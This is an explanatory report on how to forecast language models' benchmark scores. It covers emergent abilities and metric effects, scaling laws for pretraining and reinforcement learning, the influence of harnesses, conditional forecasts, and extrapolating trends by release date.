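On some tasks, the small models' scores show no trend. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores on such tasks stay near chance over a wide range of compute and then climb steeply, so extending the flat part of the curve gives the wrong forecast.

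"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gives several examples, including a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored close to zero until training compute reached about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models didn't improve sharply until $10^{23}$ FLOP. On MMLU, models trained with around $10^{22}$ FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much did far better.

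A flat curve can also lead researchers to the wrong explanation. The largest GPT-3 model scored at chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the network's design or its training objective might be responsible. PaLM, a later Google model with a similar design and about eight times the compute, scored well above chance.

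In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce apparent emergence, whereas linear or continuous ones show smooth and predictable change. Suppose a model must get all ten tokens of an answer right to receive credit, and has the same probability of getting each one right. As that probability rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score goes from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%, so steady improvement looks like a sudden jump. A short test exaggerates the effect, because a model with a true success rate of 0.1% has a 90% chance of getting nothing right on 100 questions.

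Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six of their emergent tasks, the loss on the correct answer fell while the scores stayed near chance. But they pointed out that sudden jumps also occur on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get exactly right. They also couldn't tell from the loss at what scale the scores would start to rise.

Later work found jumps that remain when the metric is continuous. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score all improved sharply once pretraining loss fell below a certain threshold. A forecaster can use a scaling law to estimate when a planned model's loss will cross that threshold, but can't locate the threshold until someone has trained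 a model that crosses it.

The small ladder models scored at chance on MMLU only when they had to answer with a letter, so some of the sudden improvement is probably from models learning to handle that format.

There is also a structural reason to expect real jumps. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a network cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, however it is scored. This is a sound counterexample to the idea that every jump comes from the metric, but the task is a constructed one. An ordinary benchmark mixes questions of many difficulties, which would tend to smooth out such thresholds. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), the three researchers who wrote the 2023 reply also accepted that some genuine discontinuities could exist.

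*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer metric shows it growing smoothly. Whatever the answer, a smooth metric helps forecasters only if they can convert it back into the score people care about.

### Forecasting when small models score zero

If all the small models score zero, a forecaster can make the test easier by known amounts. This is the method that van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, propose. They show the model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger model influence the choice of each token. The hint level $H$ measures the amount of help, and $H = 0$ is the original test. They then fit one formula to the scores at every level of compute and every hint level:

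$$\text{accuracy} = \max\left(F,\; B + \frac{A - B}{1 + e^{-(\beta_1 \log_{10} C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)}}\right)$$

$F$ is the floor for weak models, and $B$ and $A$ are the lower and upper limits of the S-shaped curve. The formula assumes that, above the floor, raising the help $H$ by 1 always has the same effect as multiplying compute by $10^{\beta_2/\beta_1}$. Once the constants are known, setting $H$ to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

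The main test used Delphi, an open series of models trained with one recipe, and the GSM8K mathematics problems. The researchers used models trained with at most $10^{20}$ FLOP to forecast the score of a model with a thousand times more compute. Their forecast was within 3 points of the true score of 25.9%. An ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models with up to $10^{22}$ FLOP reduced that error only to 12 points.

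Across all the model families and benchmarks tested, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. One of the worst forecasts without hints was based on the two smallest Qwen2.5 models. It put the 32-billion-parameter model at nearly 100% on a mathematics competition, but the model scored 12%. Both small models had scored near zero, so almost any slope would have fitted their results.

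These were backtests on existing models, and Delphi was the only family built for this kind of extrapolation. The best Delphi result also needed a stronger model that divides text into the same tokens. Predictions from each of the simpler hints were substantially off when the gap in compute was more than tenfold, although averaging the two worked better. The researchers also needed correct worked solutions, which will be hard to get for abilities that today's experts lack.

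### How many tasks scale smoothly?

The examples so far don't show how common irregular scaling is. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to an earlier set of experiments covering 46 tasks and sorted the results by the shape of the relationship between pretraining loss and score. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly enough to follow a simple formula:

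$$\text{score} = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

where $x$ is the loss on a fixed validation text, which is text kept out of training to measure the model's loss, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants.

The other 28 tasks fell into five groups. On some, models got worse as their loss improved, which researchers call inverse scaling. On others, scores changed direction, were too noisy to extrapolate, showed no trend, or improved suddenly after a flat stretch. Extending an inverse trend is risky because it can later reverse, as it did with GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect.

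The choice of validation text, on which the researchers measured loss, could also change the conclusion about the same models. They compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models appeared better at a given loss when loss was measured on C4 text, but the C4 models appeared better when it was measured on computer code. On HellaSwag, the two collections gave the same curve with one validation text and clearly different curves with the other.

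Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, give a plausible reason for this. An average loss counts every token equally, but some tokens matter much more than others for a given ability. They trained models on two mixtures of the same data sources and found different scores on HellaSwag at equal compute. When they weighted each token, using weights learned from the results of existing models, loss and scores were much more closely related. A forecaster would still have to predict the weighted loss of a model that doesn't exist yet.

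Lourie and colleagues also compared two research groups' results on ten tasks, which the groups had tested in slightly different ways. The trends looked different on three of the tasks. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in one group's results and followed a clean curve in the other's. The first group had used fewer answer choices, among other differences. BoolQ had no visible trend in one set of results because the models covered too narrow a range of losses.

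The 39% is the share of tasks that followed one particular kind of curve in one set of experiments, and the 46 tasks are not a random sample of what people want to forecast. Some of the breakthroughs may follow an S-shaped curve, which a forecaster could extrapolate with enough points on the rising part. So 61% is too high an estimate of how many tasks are impossible to predict. The study still shows that forecasters should check for a smooth trend before assuming one.

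### How much the better results change this

Lourie and colleagues claim only that scaling laws for benchmark scores are unreliable "under current practice", and they say that better ways of measuring and fitting might fix this. Their data came from only two research projects, which could share biases.

The Apple results, with an average error of 2 points, support this more hopeful reading. But Krajewski and colleagues kept the training recipe fixed and fitted the direct law only to runs above chance, so they didn't test whether it could predict a sudden rise in accuracy from the flat part of a curve. Their results are compatible with the 46-task study if smooth scaling is common under those conditions and much less common outside them.

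All three researchers behind the 46-task study then worked on a method that doesn't assume a fixed formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small neural network on the records of 144 training runs to predict how a model's accuracy will change as its training continues. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic laws, which convert the average loss into accuracy through an S-shaped curve. The network also gave intervals meant to contain the true score 80% of the time, and they did so 77.6% of the time. It correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher score in 76.6% of cases, compared with 63.7% for the logistic laws.

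This is a different kind of forecast because the network uses the model's accuracy over the first 20% of its training run. On a run costing $500 million, the developer would already have spent about $100 million. The logistic laws had the advantage of the true loss at each later point, but they did not use the new run's early scores. When Hu and colleagues removed all information about loss from their network, it kept about 90% of the improvement. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from using the run's early scores and interpreting them with a more flexible method.

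The network worked on unfamiliar models, including one with a different design, where the logistic laws' errors were about four times larger than on familiar ones. It also did well on 13 tasks left out of its training. But the largest model tested had 12 billion parameters, and every task was a classification task. Hu and colleagues did not test the method on written answers or closed frontier models.

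### Checks to run before trusting a fit

These results suggest several checks on a forecast made from small runs.

1. Plot the scores against compute, then plot the errors of the fit. If the curve is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, the formula has the wrong shape and the forecast will probably get worse with distance. Lourie, Hu and Cho recommend visual checks and regression diagnostics for every new setting.

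2. Count the runs that score clearly above chance. On a four-option test with 500 questions, a guesser's score has a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so 28% is weak evidence of ability. With MMLU's 14,042 questions, the standard deviation is 0.4 points and 28% would be strong evidence. If only one or two runs are above chance, the fit has too little to constrain it.

3. Refit the formula without the largest runs and see how far the forecast moves. A close fit is a poor substitute for this check. In the Apple experiments, the more flexible formula typically missed the points used for fitting by 0.7 points, against 1.1 for the direct law. But on larger models it missed by 2.0 points, against 1.5.

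4. Repeat the small runs with different random seeds, which change details such as the network's starting values. With several seeds for most levels of compute, van Adrichem and colleagues had an average error of 3.3 points in their GSM8K forecasts with the stronger model's help. With one seed it was 10.2.

5. Find out how thoroughly the developer tuned the small runs. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried different training settings, such as the size of the adjustments to the parameters, on models with 4 to 34 million parameters. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per size, they could not see a scaling law for loss. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so poor tuning can distort the slope as well as adding noise.

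6. Check that the small runs and the planned model use the same data mixture, question format and number of answer options. If the forecast goes through a general loss, repeat it with a second validation text. A forecast that changes substantially depends on a choice that has nothing to do with the planned model.

7. On multiple-choice tests, track the probability of the strongest wrong option as well as the correct one. If the wrong option is catching up on many questions, accuracy may stall even though the loss on correct answers keeps falling.

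8. Check whether the benchmark has a ceiling below 100%. Some questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key, and Krajewski and colleagues offer a version of their law that allows for this. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, even a model that knows every answer will score only about 95%, and a curve heading for 100% will eventually be too high.

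## Allowing for post-training, inference compute and test conditions

Most of the forecasts so far concern models that have only been pretrained, tested under fixed conditions. A commercial model has also gone through post-training, may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, and often works with tools such as a program for running code. All of these change its score without changing its pretraining compute.

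### When the model with less compute scored higher

A forecast based on training compute alone would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train but did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Earlier generations of GPT had each used roughly 100 times more training compute than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says GPT-5 would have needed about $10^{27}$ FLOP of pretraining to continue that trend.

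Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Until recently, developers typically used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed the techniques behind reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a developer that spends $2 million on post-training can now spend $20 million on pretraining instead of $200 million and get the same performance. The factor of ten is a rough estimate from limited data, and it differs between benchmarks. In the earlier worked extrapolation, going from $10^{23}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP raised the corrected accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, so a forecast at $10^{23}$ FLOP that ignored a tenfold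 reduction would be about 9 percentage points too low.

The pretraining trend seems to have held. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, extrapolated from eight Llama 3 models and found GPT-4.5 on or above the trend line. This rough check suggests that a compute-only forecast would have been about right for GPT-4.5 and too low for GPT-5.

A forecaster also can't assume that post-training will keep producing gains from so little compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase this kind of post-training compute tenfold every four months. Suppose post-training starts at 1% of pretraining compute. The first tenfold increase adds only 9% to the total, but the third multiplies the total by 5.5. Epoch AI therefore expected this growth to slow within little more than a year, and expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. When the new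 generation arrived in September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credited major investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together.

The term "training compute" is also ambiguous. Epoch AI counts only the final training run. If experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5. When a large model writes training text for a smaller one, it is unclear whether to count the large model's training compute too, since that training arguably contributed to the result.

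*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) uses "pretraining frontier" for the level of capability that developers can reach by scaling up pretraining alone. Beyond that level, a forecaster who knows only the pretraining inputs is missing much of what determines a model's score.

### The capability boundary

One way to allow for post-training is to forecast the best scores that developers can realistically get from a given amount of pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates a capability boundary, which is a high quantile of the scores that post-trained models reach at a given level of pretraining compute. It uses the 0.98 quantile, so about 98% of models at that level should score at or below the boundary.

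They chose a quantile because the maximum is too sensitive to single models and to the number of models tested. For example, one model built on the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 scored 83% on a reasoning benchmark, while the next best model with the same base scored 36%. A curve through the maximum scores would follow that one model. The researchers didn't investigate why it scored so high, but common explanations for such a gap are leaked test questions and training aimed narrowly at the benchmark.

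The boundary is an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute:

$$q(z) = y_0 + \frac{L}{1+e^{-(a+\beta z)}}, \qquad z = \log_{10} C$$

Here $C$ is the pretraining compute of the base model, $y_0$ is the lowest level of the curve and $y_0 + L$ is the highest. The slope $\beta$ can't be negative, so the boundary never falls as compute rises.

To fit the constants, the researchers use a lopsided penalty called the pinball loss. A model above the curve adds 0.98 times its distance from the curve, and a model below adds only 0.02 times its distance. This puts the curve at the right quantile. If 2% of the models are above it, raising the curve slightly saves $0.02 \times 0.98$ per unit of distance and costs $0.98 \times 0.02$, which is the same amount, so there is nothing to gain by moving it. (The researchers smooth out the kink in this penalty to make the fitting easier.)

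The data cover about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of test results for models that anyone can download, and roughly 2,000 more that the researchers tested themselves. For the main test, they divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. They fitted a boundary to each of the first three periods and checked it on the next. The table gives the results. It also shows the boundary fitted without splitting the data by period, at $10^{24}$ FLOP, which is somewhat less than twice Chinchilla's training compute.

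| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at $10^{24}$ FLOP | Check on the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 82.8% | Too many models above it at first |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70.0% | Within 2 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 56.3% | Within 2 points |
| MATH Level 5 | Hardest problems in a mathematics set | 53.9% | Too many models above it at first, by more than on IFEval |
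| MUSR | Reasoning in several steps | 53.5% | Within 2 points |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Within 2 points |

The last column gives the coverage error, which is the share of new models at or below the boundary minus the intended 98%. A poor boundary can still have an error within 2 points. A boundary at a score of 100%, which no model could exceed, would have an error of +2 points. At an error of −2 points, 4% of new models exceed the boundary, twice the intended share.

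The pinball loss is a better test because it also penalizes a boundary that is too high. On the following period, the S-shaped curve had a pinball loss about 21% lower than that of a flat line that ignored compute, and a more flexible curve did no better than the S-shaped one. So knowing pretraining compute moderately improves predictions of the upper range of scores.

The researchers checked each boundary only at levels of compute that occurred in both periods, to avoid extrapolating. Their main result is therefore that a boundary fitted in one quarter stays roughly right in the next for models of similar size. It provides little evidence about a model with ten times more compute than any in the data, which is the kind a frontier developer wants to forecast. Among base models that appeared at least ten times in a period, the largest had 72 billion parameters.

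The additional models, released up to March 2026, extend the test over a longer period. The boundaries fitted to the leaderboard stayed above the best new scores on most tasks, and the main exceptions were in mathematics. Here too, a boundary that was too high would have passed this test.

The boundary moved most in mathematics. The researchers also fitted a separate model that uses parameter count and release date instead of compute. In that fit, the estimated boundary for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of the rise may come from longer pretraining, since models of the same size can use very different amounts of compute. Even so, the 53.9% in the table should be reported with a date. Among frontier models on public leaderboards, the researchers found no gain in mathematics from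 additional compute, although GPQA scores still rose with it.

How much to allow for post-training depends on the task. Models that had only been pretrained scored close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. A forecast based on pretraining alone is therefore much more reliable for a test of knowledge than for a test of mathematics or instruction following.

The boundary also isn't a forecast for one planned model. About one model in fifty exceeds the 42.4% for GPQA, so the median forecast for an ordinary model with $10^{24}$ FLOP should be lower. A leading developer with a strong post-training team might reasonably expect its model to score near the boundary or even above it, because most models on the leaderboard come from people with far fewer resources.

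### Forecasting reinforcement learning from the early part of a run

After pretraining, the developer can make a new forecast from the first part of the reinforcement-learning run. During the run, the model attempts each problem many times and a program grades each attempt.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied how the success rate rises during such runs, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). They fit this formula:

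$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting success rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C$ is the reinforcement-learning compute so far, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. $B$ sets how quickly the success rate approaches the ceiling. With $B = 1.7$, the value for their longest run, the model has made 76% of its gain at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 98% at ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$.

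That run trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. The researchers fitted the S-shaped curve to the results up to 50,000 hours, leaving out the first 1,500, and got a ceiling of 0.645. The success rate levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same results gave a ceiling of 1.0. When they left out the first 5,000 hours instead, the power law's ceiling fell to 0.74, while the S-shaped curve's stayed at 0.645. From three repeated runs of a smaller experiment, the researchers estimated an error margin of 0.02 on the ceiling. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 hours, and it again closely matched the results up to 45,000.

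These are good results, but the forecasts extrapolate only by factors of two to three, and the developer has to complete a third to a half of the run first. The success rate is also measured on 1,000 problems held out from the training set, so it reflects performance on the same kind of problem the model is being trained on. In runs with small batches, which use fewer attempts for each adjustment, this rate kept improving after scores on outside benchmarks had stalled.

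The forecast also applies to only one recipe. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, so a forecaster who knows the planned compute but not the recipe could easily be wrong by 9 points. Allowing longer answers slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. Some recipes broke down, and the researchers' first baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours.

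Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested whether such forecasts also work on outside benchmarks. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in two ways, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics and code. For each run, they fitted the formula above and a simpler one, in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score:

$$R(C) = R_0 + B_{\text{lin}} \log(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

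The simple formula and the S-shaped curve, both fitted to the first 200 training steps, matched the early scores almost perfectly. Training then continued to step 350, nearly twice the compute. In these later steps, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the simple formula, while the run with code levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics benchmarks and for the average score, but much less reliable for coding and planning.

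An invented example shows why the early part of a run isn't enough to determine which formula to use. The run follows an S-shaped curve with $R_0 = 0.20$, $A = 0.65$, $B = 1$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 10{,}000$ GPU-hours, and the straight-line law is drawn through the curve's first three points.

| GPU-hours | S-shaped law | Straight-line law |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| 10,000 | 0.425 | 0.425 |
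| 20,000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 40,000 | 0.560 | 0.575 |
| 80,000 | 0.600 | 0.650 |
| 160,000 | 0.624 | 0.725 |

The two laws agree exactly on the runs used for fitting. At twice the compute they differ by 1.5 points, which noise could hide, but at eight times they differ by 10. A successful test at twice the compute is therefore weak evidence for a longer extrapolation, and a careful forecaster would state a range that covers both predictions. In practice, developers extrapolate much further than twice the compute. Khatri and colleagues note that reinforcement-learning compute increased more than tenfold between two successive OpenAI reasoning models, o1 and o3.

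Reinforcement learning can also improve one metric while making another worse. Cheng and colleagues found that, after training, a model often solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a planning task, both measures improved, from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024. The same mathematics training changed the scores of a Qwen model and a Gemma model in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics, so a forecaster can't take a gain measured on one base model and add it to the forecast for another.

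### Two scores for one model on the same day

Even a finished model can get different scores on the same benchmark. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new model got two very different results on ARC-AGI-3 on 3 September 2026. This benchmark puts a model in unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and goals by playing.

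ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the organisation that runs the benchmark, gives both results:

| Harness | What the model keeps between requests | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its hidden reasoning, with longer conversations compressed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

The 37-point difference is more than three times the largest error in the model-ladder forecasts. A forecaster who predicted that GPT-6 Astra would score 65% on ARC-AGI-3, without specifying the harness, would have been almost exactly right on one harness and about 37 points off on the other.

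The higher-scoring run was also the cheaper one, so more spending doesn't explain the result. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter when the testers set its reasoning effort to "none", 34 points higher than it scored with the Standard harness at maximum effort. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter, probably because it didn't have to work out the same things repeatedly.

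The effect should not have surprised anyone who followed the benchmark. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same two changes, keeping the reasoning and compressing long conversations, with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the size of the effect would have been hard to predict from that result. The changes tripled the older model's score, whereas Astra's score was already 62.7% without the adapter, so it could not triple, and was 1.6 times as high with it.

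Comparing scores from different harnesses also distorts the apparent rate of progress. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but, as TNW points out, the lower score came from the Standard harness. With both models on that harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain but 37 points smaller than the reported one.

Which score to forecast depends on what the forecast is for. A standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it tests them all the same way. Forecasters who want to know what a customer or attacker could do with a model should predict its score with the best harness the customer or attacker is likely to have.

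### Writing a conditional forecast

A forecaster can account for these choices by giving a separate probability distribution for each important set of conditions. The conditions fall into four categories.

| Heading | What to state | Who decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Range of compute, and whether it includes models that wrote training data | Developer |
| Post-training | Base or post-trained model, planned reinforcement-learning compute, and the recipe if known | Developer |
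| Inference | Reasoning setting, limit on tokens or dollars per task, and number of attempts | Tester |
| Harness | Name and version, tools, and what the model keeps between requests | Tester |

The forecaster can usually specify the tester's choices in advance, because a benchmark's organisers publish their rules. The developer's choices are harder to specify, because only the developer knows its plans for post-training. An outsider has to guess them and should widen the distribution accordingly. A forecast that lists every possible condition is useless, since the exact combination will probably never occur and nobody will be able to score it.

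This invented example shows a suitably detailed forecast. The post-trained model from a run with $3$ to $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP of pretraining will make one attempt at each task on a private test set, with no web access and at most $5 of inference per task. On the 1 October version of the organisers' harness, the median forecast is 60%, with an 80% interval from 46% to 74%. On the developer's own harness, with the same limits, the median is 88%, with an 80% interval from 68% to 97%. The forecast is void if the pretraining compute falls outside the stated range.

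Someone who needs a single probability can combine the two cases. Suppose the forecaster gives the model a 5% chance of scoring above 80% on the organisers' harness and a 70% chance on the developer's, and thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the published result will come from the organisers' harness. The overall chance that the published score will be above 80% is

$$0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.70 = 0.245$$

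or about 25%. The forecaster should publish the separate figures too. If the organisers' harness turns out to be the one used, the 5% is the forecast of the model's ability to score, while the 25% also depends on a guess about the tester.

Averaging the two medians with the same weights gives about 68%, which is in the upper part of one interval and at the bottom of the other, so it isn't a good central forecast for either harness.

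The forecaster can get some evidence about the harness's effect before the new model exists by testing a current model both ways. For post-training, the forecaster can publish a forecast before pretraining and update it when the first part of the reinforcement-learning run is complete. Each version should state its date and how much of the run had finished, so that nobody mistakes a forecast made halfway through training for one made before it began.

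## Predicting the best score by a future date

To forecast the best score by a future date, outsiders extend the trend in the published results of hundreds of models from many developers. They use this method because they can't train small versions of the next frontier model and rarely know how much compute its developer will use. It doesn't require knowing how any developer trains its models, but it assumes that developers will keep improving them at something like the recent pace.

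### Compute as a common scale

Early forecasts of this kind used training compute to compare models from different developers. In 2024, David Owen did this with BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. Raw compute is a poor scale because many developers train small models for much longer than the scaling law recommends. Owen therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that would reach the same loss under the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. With the corrected constants given earlier, Gopher's $5.0 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP falls to about $2.5 \times 10^{23}$, because Gopher had too little data for its size.

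Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), who adopted this adjustment, report that Owen could predict aggregate performance on BIG-Bench but not performance on individual tasks.

Averaging explains much of the difference. Suppose a forecaster predicts scores on 25 tasks. Each prediction has an independent error of about 15 points, and all of them share an error of about 5 points. The typical error on a single task is $\sqrt{15^2 + 5^2}$, or 15.8 points. In the average over the 25 tasks, the independent errors shrink to $15/\sqrt{25} = 3$ points but the shared error stays at 5, so the typical error is $\sqrt{3^2 + 5^2}$, or 5.8 points. An accurate forecast of an average is therefore weak evidence that the same method will accurately predict a particular skill.

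### A few factors behind many benchmarks

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) replaced compute with a measure of ability derived from benchmark scores. They collected the results of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks, then used principal component analysis to find weighted sums of the scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first sum, roughly a measure of general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation. Adding two more, which emphasised reasoning and programming, raised this to about 97%.

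Ruan and colleagues call a model's values on these sums its capabilities, $S$. They connect them to compute and to a harder benchmark with two equations:

$$S \approx \theta_f \log C + \nu_f, \qquad \text{score} \approx \sigma(\beta^{\top} S + \alpha)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ are specific to each model family $f$ and describe how efficiently its developer turns compute into capabilities. The constants $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are the same for every family, so the forecaster can fit them to all the models at once, even if developers use compute very differently.

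The researchers fitted the second equation to 47 models with no more compute than Llama-2-7B ($8.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP) and tested it on 30 larger ones. They tested sudden improvement on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, and the capability measures predicted the larger models' scores much more accurately than compute did. For the two arithmetic tasks, they had to lower the compute limit to a quarter of that level because too many of the smaller models already had nearly perfect scores. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts held up again, which is stronger evidence than a backtest because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit those models.

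The same approach predicted how well GPT-4 would do on two collections of agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions instead of answering one question. The researchers fitted the curve to models that scored more than 10 points lower. But they held out only the top tenth of the models, which was GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection and GPT-4 alone on the other.

Pimpale and colleagues point out that the main obstacle to using this method for an early forecast is the need to test some models from a new family on the easier benchmarks first. Ruan and colleagues can estimate a finished model's score on an expensive test from its scores on cheaper ones, but to predict next year's best score, a forecaster also has to predict how capable next year's models will be.

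### From a release date to a score

Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways to predict the best benchmark score by a future date. Each uses either training compute or release date to predict the score, either directly or by first predicting one of two measures of general ability. These measures are PC-1, the general-ability sum of Ruan and colleagues, and the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. On the standard Elo scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons.

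The route through Elo takes two fits:

$$\text{Elo} = c \times \text{date} + d, \qquad \text{score} = \sigma(e \times \text{Elo} + f)$$

The researchers fitted the first equation only to frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten. They fitted the second to all the models, assuming that Elo and benchmark scores are related in the same way for strong and weak models.

For the backtest, they sorted 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard by release date and divided them into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on. The table gives the root-mean-square error for frontier models across six benchmarks, in percentage points. This measure squares the errors before averaging them, so large misses count for more.

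| Route to the score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was a better predictor than compute in both indirect methods. It reflects everything that has improved over time, including training methods and compute. But the date itself doesn't cause improvement, so the forecast fails if the pace of progress changes.

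The indirect methods of forecasting from the release date were also more accurate than the direct one, whereas Krajewski and colleagues found the direct method better for models trained with one recipe. A likely reason is that a direct forecast can use only the few frontier models, while the second step of an indirect forecast can use every model.

These errors are too small to use as an estimate of the error in a forecast a year ahead, because some of the test periods lasted only two months. The tests also included few frontier models, and the researchers picked the best methods using the same results they reported.

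### Scoring the forecasts for January 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on three agent benchmarks using Elo ratings. They chose Elo over PC-1, which had done slightly better in the backtest, because almost all frontier models had Elo ratings, while many lacked the benchmark results needed for PC-1.

In SWE-bench Verified, an agent tries to fix real bugs in software projects. Cybench consists of hacking challenges, and RE-Bench of research-engineering problems, with RE-Bench scored so that 1 is the level of human experts. The researchers tested 17 models on the first two with a simple harness, which gave the model a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and stopped it after 50 messages. For RE-Bench they used METR's results. They called forecasts for such setups "low elicitation". Their "high elicitation" forecasts also used the best scores on public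 leaderboards, where agents often had much more elaborate harnesses.

| Benchmark | Low elicitation, January 2026 | High elicitation, January 2026 | Forecast date for a high score, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

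The dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench are for high elicitation, and the RE-Bench date is for low elicitation.

The 87% forecast turned out slightly too high. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) lists the scores developers had reported by December 2025. The best was 80.9%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, followed by 80.0% for GPT-5.2. An error of about 6 points is quite good for a forecast made almost a year earlier. The best public agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 62.2%, so a forecaster who assumed no further progress would have been almost 19 points too low.

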